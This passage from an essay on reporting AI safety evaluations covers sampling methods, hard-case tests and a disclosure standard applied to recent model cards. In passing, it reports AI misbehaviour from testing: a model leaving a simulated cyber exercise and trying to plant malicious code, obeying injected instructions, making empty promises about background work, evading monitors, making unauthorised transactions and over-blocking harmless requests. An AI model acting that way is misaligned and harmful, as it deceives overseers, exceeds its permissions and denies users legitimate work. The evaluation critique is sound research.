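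A developer that doesn't know these failure rates can estimate them by sampling each group separately. Suppose it grades 10,000 of the 100,000 risky conversations and 190,000 of the other 99.9 million. Each risky conversation in the sample stands for 10 in the full traffic, and each of the others stands for about 526. The developer should find about 500 failures in the risky sample and 4 in the other, which represent about 5,000 and 2,000 failures overall. The total of 7,000 in 100 million is again 7 per 100,000.

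The table shows how the split affects the precision of the estimate. The margins are approximate because so few failures come from the larger group.

| How the developer divides 200,000 graded conversations | Risky failures found | Other failures found | Estimate per 100,000, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (about 200 are risky) | 10 | 4 | 7 ± 3.7 |
| 10,000 risky and 190,000 others | 500 | 4 | 7 ± 2.1 |
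| 100,000 risky and 100,000 others | 5,000 | 2 | 7 ± 2.8 |

The second sample is as precise as a random sample of about 640,000 conversations. Grading more of the risky conversations makes the estimate worse, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about the other group.

The benefit therefore grows as the filter misses fewer failures. If a better filter left a failure rate of 0.0002% in the larger group, the overall rate would be 5.2 per 100,000. The same split would measure that rate to within about 0.8 per 100,000, whereas a random sample would need about 3.4 million conversations to be as precise.

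A poor filter widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. If it puts a dangerous conversation in the wrong group, the developer still has a known chance of drawing that conversation and still gives it the right weight.

Weighted sampling also measures the failure rate within relevant conversations, a figure OpenAI hasn't published for GPT-5.4. In the example, the sample of 10,000 risky conversations would give a failure rate of 5%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. Parents and regulators could use that rate directly if the filter picks out the conversations they care about.

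A related technique, active testing, uses a cheaper model to estimate which cases will be most informative to grade. It samples those cases more often, then weights the results to remove the bias this introduces (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021, *Active Testing*).

#### Why past failures can't be reweighted

A hard-case set also contains far more risky conversations than ordinary use does. To correct its score for this with weights, a developer would need to know each conversation's chance of entering the set.

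In the earlier worked example, the set contained 50 conversations on which the old model failed half the time (type A) and 10 on which it failed a tenth of the time (type B). If the developer knew those chances, it could count each type A conversation twice and each type B conversation ten times. The new model fails on about 5 of each type, which gives 5 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 60 failures, the correct number for all 10,000 conversations.

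In practice, a developer doesn't know how likely each conversation was to end up in the test set. To estimate this, it would have to run the old model many times on every conversation in the set. It would also have to account for users who didn't report a bad reply, staff who discarded a case as uninteresting, and any rewriting of the conversations.

Even if the developer knew every conversation's chance of entering the hard-case set, reweighting couldn't account for conversations that the old model always handles well. Their chance of entering is zero, so the set contains none of them. These are the conversations in which a new model's new failures would appear. The developer could reweight a hard-case set only if it drew the cases from all traffic, gave every conversation some chance of selection and recorded that chance.

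### Forecasting rarer failures

Williams and colleagues suggest that weighted sampling could let deployment simulation measure failures rarer than its current limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages. They cite several papers that address the same problem in other settings.

A failure can be rare because few people ask the question that triggers it, or because the model usually answers the question safely. Replaying each conversation once will normally miss the second kind. *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026), by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, is about these unlikely outputs.

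In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures from the chance that each question will produce a harmful answer. In a small test, these chances may all be so low that the tester sees no harmful answers. But the highest chances in the sample grow predictably as the number of questions increases, so the researchers can extend the pattern to much larger numbers. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

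This method helps a developer that tests thousands of questions prepare for millions. It works only if the later questions are of the same kind as the tested ones, so it can't forecast a failure that only a new type of request would trigger.

### What only hard-case tests can reach

Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in ten million conversations. A developer would need a random sample of about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Yet at 3.2 billion replies a week, a mistake that happens once in ten million replies would happen about 320 times.

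Weighted sampling can find such a failure if the developer knows roughly which conversations to sample. Suppose all the failures occur in a group that the developer can recognise and that makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations. The failure rate within the group is then 1 in 1,000, and about 3,000 conversations from it would give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But past traffic has to contain enough conversations from the group.

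Neither condition holds for a danger that arises only with a new ability or in a situation that hasn't happened yet. People who want to misuse a model also don't behave like a random sample. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, a request that was absent from last month's traffic may appear thousands of times. For these risks, testers have to create the situation themselves.

According to OpenAI's card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra through difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and its actions included trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went outside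 the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

These figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack real software. Few users run such exercises, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which may have affected what it did. But OpenAI's replay of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks could have missed this behaviour entirely, and developers need to know about it even if the situation rarely arises.

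## What a fair safety update should report

Developers need hard-case tests to find dangerous failures, and samples of ordinary use to learn how often users encounter them. When a company announces that a model has become safer, these ten items would let readers tell whether a number comes from hard-case tests or ordinary use, and how far to trust it.

| Item | What to report | Mistake it prevents |
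|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | How the developer chose the cases, which model's failures it used, when, and how many cases it searched and kept | Taking a score on hand-picked conversations for a rate among users |
| Both failure rates | The old and new rates in every category, with counts and 95% intervals | Confusing points with relative changes, or chance with progress |
| Old model rerun | The old model's new score on the same cases, with the same grader, settings and safeguards | Crediting the new model with the old one's bad luck or with a changed test |
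| Second comparison | Results on cases that nobody chose from the old model's failures | Counting repairs but missing new failures |
| Everyday rate | Failures per 100,000 replies, and which traffic that covers | Assuming that the gain on hard cases reached users |
| Rate within relevant conversations | Failures as a share of replies in conversations where the risk arises | Taking a tiny overall rate as reassurance about people in crisis |
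| Harmless requests | The share that each model refuses | Rewarding a model for refusing more of everything |
| Grader | Its version, and its error rates on each model's replies | Mistaking a lenient grader for a safer model |
| Training overlap | Whether the new model trained on these cases or similar ones | Mistaking memorised cases for general skill |
| Check after release | The forecast made before release and the rate measured afterwards | Leaving a wrong forecast uncorrected |

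Several of these items take only a sentence or an extra column to report. A developer who has run a test already knows how many cases it holds and which grader scored it.

### Describing the test cases

A good description of the test cases can be short: "In June we drew 1,000 conversations at random from the 40,000 in which Model A broke our self-harm policy. We haven't changed them since, and we didn't train Model B on them." A reader can see from this that the comparison puts Model A at a disadvantage.

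A safety update should name the model used to develop a test, because that can affect how much the result is worth. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether a model would follow instructions from other AI agents. The model had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board with posts urging it to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised the test to bring out this kind of behaviour, but doesn't say which model it was running at the time. The comparison favours Astra if OpenAI revised the test until Sol failed, but Astra's result is impressive if OpenAI was trying to make Astra fail and couldn't.

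A developer that uses its customers' conversations for both training and testing should also explain how it keeps the two sets of data separate. Outsiders struggle to learn even basic facts about such data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item, and Google scored zero on naming the five largest sources of data from its own products and services that went into its model.

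### Rates, counts and conditions

A developer free to report either a relative or an absolute figure can pick the more flattering one. In October 2025, OpenAI led with relative reductions in failures of 65% to 80% and didn't publish the rates. In July 2026, when it forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave both rates and stressed that the absolute one remained low. Both statements were accurate, and OpenAI may not have deliberately chosen the more flattering figures. Readers would be better informed if every update gave both rates, whether they rose or fell.

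Counts matter most when a score rests on a handful of cases. OpenAI tests whether a second AI model, the monitor, can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. One test covers empty promises to keep working in the background after the reply. GPT-5.6 Sol made so few of these promises that each of its scores rested on two to five cases, and OpenAI called the apparent decline in the monitor's performance "highly uncertain". It also warned that its error bars can look misleadingly small when the monitor catches none of the cases. Printing the count solves this, because a reader who sees "2 of 4" knows not to trust the 50% when the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

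The reported rates should also come from the product that people use. OpenAI did this well in its tests of Astra on workplace tasks such as email and sales, which it designed to provoke mistakes. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. These are the rates of unintended outcomes:

| Outcome | Policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
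|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | Without | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| | With | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Without | 38.0% | 6.8% | 82% |
| | With | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |

Tested without the policy, Astra looks like a much larger advance over Sol than users will notice, because the policy already prevented most of Sol's mistakes. Both comparisons are worth having, since the one without the policy is a better measure of training and the one with it is closer to what customers get.

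Model names don't always identify which product a failure rate describes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A failure rate for Mythos in those fields could therefore be badly wrong for Fable.

### Failures in ordinary use

A company should report an everyday failure rate for each model it releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes but forecast everyday failures only for Sol, the largest. On the hard gore cases, the smaller Terra and Luna failed 40% and 41.5% of the time, compared with 29% for Sol. Nobody outside the company can tell whether their everyday rates are also higher, and customers may well prefer these cheaper models for high-volume work.

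Any filter for rare dangers also flags some harmless conversations, which can make the failure rate within relevant conversations look too low. Suppose 1,000 conversations involve suicidal intent and the model fails in 100 of them, or 10%. If the filter also flags 3,000 harmless conversations with no failures, the rate appears to be 2.5%. The developer should have people check a sample of the flagged conversations and publish the share that was relevant.

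In its October post, OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. Adding up the categories would therefore count some people more than once, so a developer that reports a total should count each person once.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on most safety tests, and so would a filter that blocks everything. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests, of which 90 were harmful, and the new ones block 1,000, of which 180 are harmful. The new safeguards would stop twice as many harmful requests, but they would also block 820 harmless ones instead of 10. OpenAI acknowledged that the new safeguards could get in the way of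 legitimate users, and let them retry a blocked request with a less capable model. It didn't say in the announcement how much of the blocked activity was harmless.

Developers can report how a model handles harmful requests alongside how it handles benign ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to a high share of harmful requests and refused benign ones about as rarely as any recent model. OpenAI plotted Astra's safe handling of harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and found that Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

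For coding agents, the equivalent is to check whether the model also finished the job, since a model that does nothing will never overwrite a user's files. In OpenAI's test of this, Sol avoided overwriting data slightly less often than GPT-5.5, but each model completed the task correctly without overwriting data in 44% of cases.

### The grader

OpenAI already publishes one correction for a grader's known bias. On HealthBench, its test of health advice, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something the grader rewards, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the eight models in the table, 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, and its corrected score of 50.9 was the lowest. OpenAI prints the raw score, the corrected score and the average length, so readers who disagree with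 the penalty can apply a different one.

Safety graders may also respond to length or to stock phrases such as a crisis line number. A developer that has measured such a bias should publish it in the same way.

A safety update that relies on human graders should report what else those people did for the project. OpenAI described the clinicians who rated replies in October as independent. Clinicians in its network did one or more jobs, including writing ideal responses, advising on the approach and rating models' replies. Some may therefore have rated a model on how well it followed their own advice. Their expertise would still make their ratings valuable, but a few raters with no earlier part in the work would provide a useful check.

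A borderline grade, between pass and fail, helps with disputed replies. Anthropic counted borderline responses as well as failed ones when it compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on conversations about elections. Separate counts let readers see whether an update fixed clear violations or only turned borderline replies into passing ones.

### Checking forecasts and correcting mistakes

A forecast is only useful as a check if the developer says beforehand how large an error would count against it. OpenAI has a method for this, which it used to compare simulated GPT-5.5 traffic with the real thing. If the simulation contains k₁ failures and the real sample k₂, and the true rates are equal, then about 90% of the time chance alone will keep the two measured rates within this factor of each other:

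e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

With 10 failures in each sample, chance alone could plausibly make the measured rate differ from the forecast by a factor of about 2.1, so a measured rate twice the forecast would be little evidence that the forecast was wrong. With 100 failures in each, that factor falls to about 1.26, and a twofold difference would show that something was wrong with the forecast. A developer could publish this range with its forecast before release, then publish the measured rate a few months later.

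When a safety update contains a mistake, the developer should publish a dated correction. OpenAI opens the Astra card with a change log, which had six entries by the end of September 2026. In one entry, OpenAI reports that it had run Astra's HealthBench tests with the wrong configuration and has replaced the scores. In another, it reports that it removed a chart comparing models because the chart caused confusion. Anyone who had quoted the old figures could use the log to find out what had changed.

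### A rule for headlines

Most people will read only the headline or the first paragraph, so the most important context has to fit there. Every percentage should appear with a description of the conversations it was measured on. This rule would have prevented many of the errors in the press coverage of October 2025.

In the summary under its October headline, OpenAI described the update as "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". The range combines three areas, and the self-harm figure includes the effect of other safeguards. A reader also can't tell from this sentence that the figures are estimates from ChatGPT traffic, or that the comparison is with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. A version that met the standard might read:

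> We estimate that in challenging mental health conversations on ChatGPT, the new GPT-5 breaks our guidelines 65% less often than the August version, down from A to B per 1,000 replies.

OpenAI would have to supply A and B, and it presumably had estimates of both when it calculated the 65%. The update would also need separate sentences for the self-harm figures, the emotional reliance figures, and the results on hard cases, with a note on how OpenAI chose those cases.

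A rule about percentages alone would be easy to avoid by using adjectives. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and gave no figure. "Significantly" could mean that the difference was large or only that it was unlikely to be due to chance. The rule should therefore apply to every claim that one model is safer than another. The overview's claim about workplace tasks shows that this needn't take much space, since OpenAI could have written:

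> In workplace tests designed to provoke mistakes, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 8.0%, both with the instructions that users get by default.

### How four updates score

The table applies the standard to two of OpenAI's posts and two of its system cards. "No" means the item doesn't appear alongside the safety scores.

| Item | October 2025 post | May 2026 post | GPT-5.6 card | GPT-6 Astra card |
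|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Partly: rule and rough size | Partly: rule in outline | Partly: rule in outline | Partly: rule in outline |
| Both failure rates | Partly: hard cases, no intervals | No | Partly: no counts or intervals | Partly: intervals for jailbreaks |
| Old model rerun | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Second comparison | Partly: traffic and clinicians | Unclear | Yes: replayed traffic | Yes: replayed coding tasks |
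| Everyday rate | No: relative change only | No | Yes: Sol only | Partly: coding by OpenAI's staff |
| Rate within relevant conversations | No | No | No | No |
| Harmless requests | No | Partly: no figures | Partly: one coding test | Yes: in a chart |
| Grader | Partly: agreement between clinicians | No | Partly: warnings, no error rates | No |
| Training overlap | No | No | No | Partly: for several tests |
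| Check after release | Partly: relative change only | No | Promised | Promised |

Adding up the answers to rank the updates would be a mistake, because the items aren't equally important. The Astra card does well on training overlap and harmless requests, but someone worried about vulnerable ChatGPT users would learn more from the GPT-5.6 card's forecast of bad mental health replies. That reader would most want the rate of such replies within relevant conversations, which none of the four updates gives.

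The May post does worst, although it came out seven months after the October one and covered similar risks. In it, OpenAI reported that its safety summaries, the temporary notes about earlier conversations, averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. It didn't say who or what had scored them, and it didn't give the failure rates of the model that uses the summaries, which matter more to users. It also reported that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That check is sensible, but readers need to know how many people compared how many replies, because a small study could easily miss a real loss of quality.

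The two system cards do better, but far fewer people will read a long technical document than a company's blog post. Including the selection rule and both failure rates in the post would do more good than adding another table to a system card.

### Reports from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's recent cards are stronger on some items that OpenAI tends to miss. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives margins of error for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, shows results with and without the claude.ai system prompt, and uses scenarios written by Anthropic's experts. It also reports that some unwanted actions by the model occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate has a stated denominator, but a count would be more informative than "fewer than", and the rate covers only the kind of use that Anthropic monitored.

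Anthropic has also reported bad news in its summaries. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and in June it disclosed that its new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before.

By contrast, the GPT-5.6 card's section on tests with simulated users shows a large rise in the self-harm failure rate, which OpenAI doesn't comment on there. The rate was 2.3% for GPT-5.4, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the mental health scores from the same tests, readers can't tell whether the models got worse or the cases changed.

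Google's reports are harder to compare with these, partly because they focus on other questions. Most of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The standard here applies to the report's section on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, but not to much of the work on severe risks, which measures what a model can do.

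Google also spreads information across documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for how the company evaluated the model. This avoids repetition, but it works only if readers can tell whether Google has since changed the older card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one date for each card, usually that of the last update, and doesn't summarize what changed.

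### Promises to publish

A company also has to publish its report in time to be useful. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at a July 2023 meeting convened by the Biden administration and at an international summit in 2024. Google has since published a card, which Google DeepMind lists as updated on June 27, 2025, but anyone deciding whether to use the model in its first weeks had to do so without one.

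These promises were voluntary, so critics had no obvious way to make Google act. A company could also keep a promise to publish a report by publishing one with very little detail. Any future commitment should therefore specify what the report must contain and require the company to publish it on the day of release.

### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can check some of the standard by reading. They can recalculate relative reductions, compare a score with earlier documents and sometimes work out the size of a test from its percentages. They can also see whether an item is reported. Stanford CRFM scores companies this way, awarding points for disclosure, such as one for disclosing the name of the company's web crawler and how websites can opt out. Such a score puts some pressure on companies to publish but doesn't show that what they publish is true.

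Researchers with access to the models can test other items themselves. They can write harmless requests and count how many each model refuses, or compare the old and new models on cases that the developer never saw. They have to do this before the developer retires the old model, so a fair update would say how long that model will remain available. Outside tests cover only the version that researchers can access, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer app.

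Readers have to trust the developer about the selection rule, the training overlap and the rates in ordinary use unless an auditor can check them against the developer's private records. The auditor would need access to the test cases, the training data and a sample of graded traffic, probably inside the company and under a confidentiality agreement.

A developer could easily make a later audit more convincing by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test set before testing a new model. The hash is a short code calculated from the test set's contents. Nobody could reconstruct the conversations from it, but changing even one word would produce a different hash. An auditor who later saw the test set could then confirm that the developer hadn't added or dropped cases after seeing the scores.

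### Objections to fuller reporting

#### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to read, and calculating the rate within relevant conversations means labelling some users as possibly suicidal or psychotic. That gives developers a serious reason to do the work carefully, but a weaker reason to withhold the result, because a rate such as "40 failures in 10,000 conversations" identifies nobody. OpenAI also already does this labelling. In October 2025 it estimated the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and for its GPT-5.6 forecasts it used only conversations from people who allow it to learn from their data. Respecting that choice leaves some users out of the sample, which the update should state next to the rate.

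#### Cost

The computing time needed looks modest for a large developer. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. If replaying and grading a conversation took a full minute on one chip, running 200,000 conversations through two models would take about 6,700 hours, or about 1% of the time OpenAI used. Expert time is scarcer. If two clinicians each spent five minutes on every one of 3,000 replies, they would need 500 hours in total. A company with a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists could manage that, but perhaps a start-up could not. A start-up could reasonably check a smaller sample and publish the wider interval.

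#### Help to attackers

A list of weak categories might show people who want to misuse a model where to start. But the standard doesn't require developers to publish the test conversations, and they shouldn't, since other developers might train on them and spoil the test. Knowing that a set contains 1,000 cases from June wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI has already disclosed more sensitive information than that, saying in its overview of Astra that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

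The objection is stronger for a specific jailbreak that still works. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. A developer could publish the details only after those steps, and show them to a government testing body in the meantime.

#### False comfort from tiny rates

A safety update should report the overall failure rate alongside the failure rate within relevant conversations and the number of replies the product sends each week. The overall rate alone can sound safe, and a company could use it to dismiss a real problem. Suppose a risk arises in 0.05% of messages, and the model responds badly to 10% of those and makes no such mistakes elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 5 per 100,000 replies. If it gets twice as bad and fails 20% of the people who need help, the overall rate is still only 10 per 100,000. The update shouldn't omit the overall rate, though,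 because readers would then rely on the hard-case score, which can mislead them just as badly by overstating the risk.

#### Less disclosure

Companies that publish a lot attract most of the criticism. This section can point out gaps in OpenAI's forecasts only because OpenAI published the forecasts, and a demanding standard could lead a cautious company to publish less. Reviewers can reduce that risk by treating a missing report as worse than an incomplete one. They could also ask for the most useful items first: the selection rule with its source model, both failure rates with counts, and the rate within relevant conversations.
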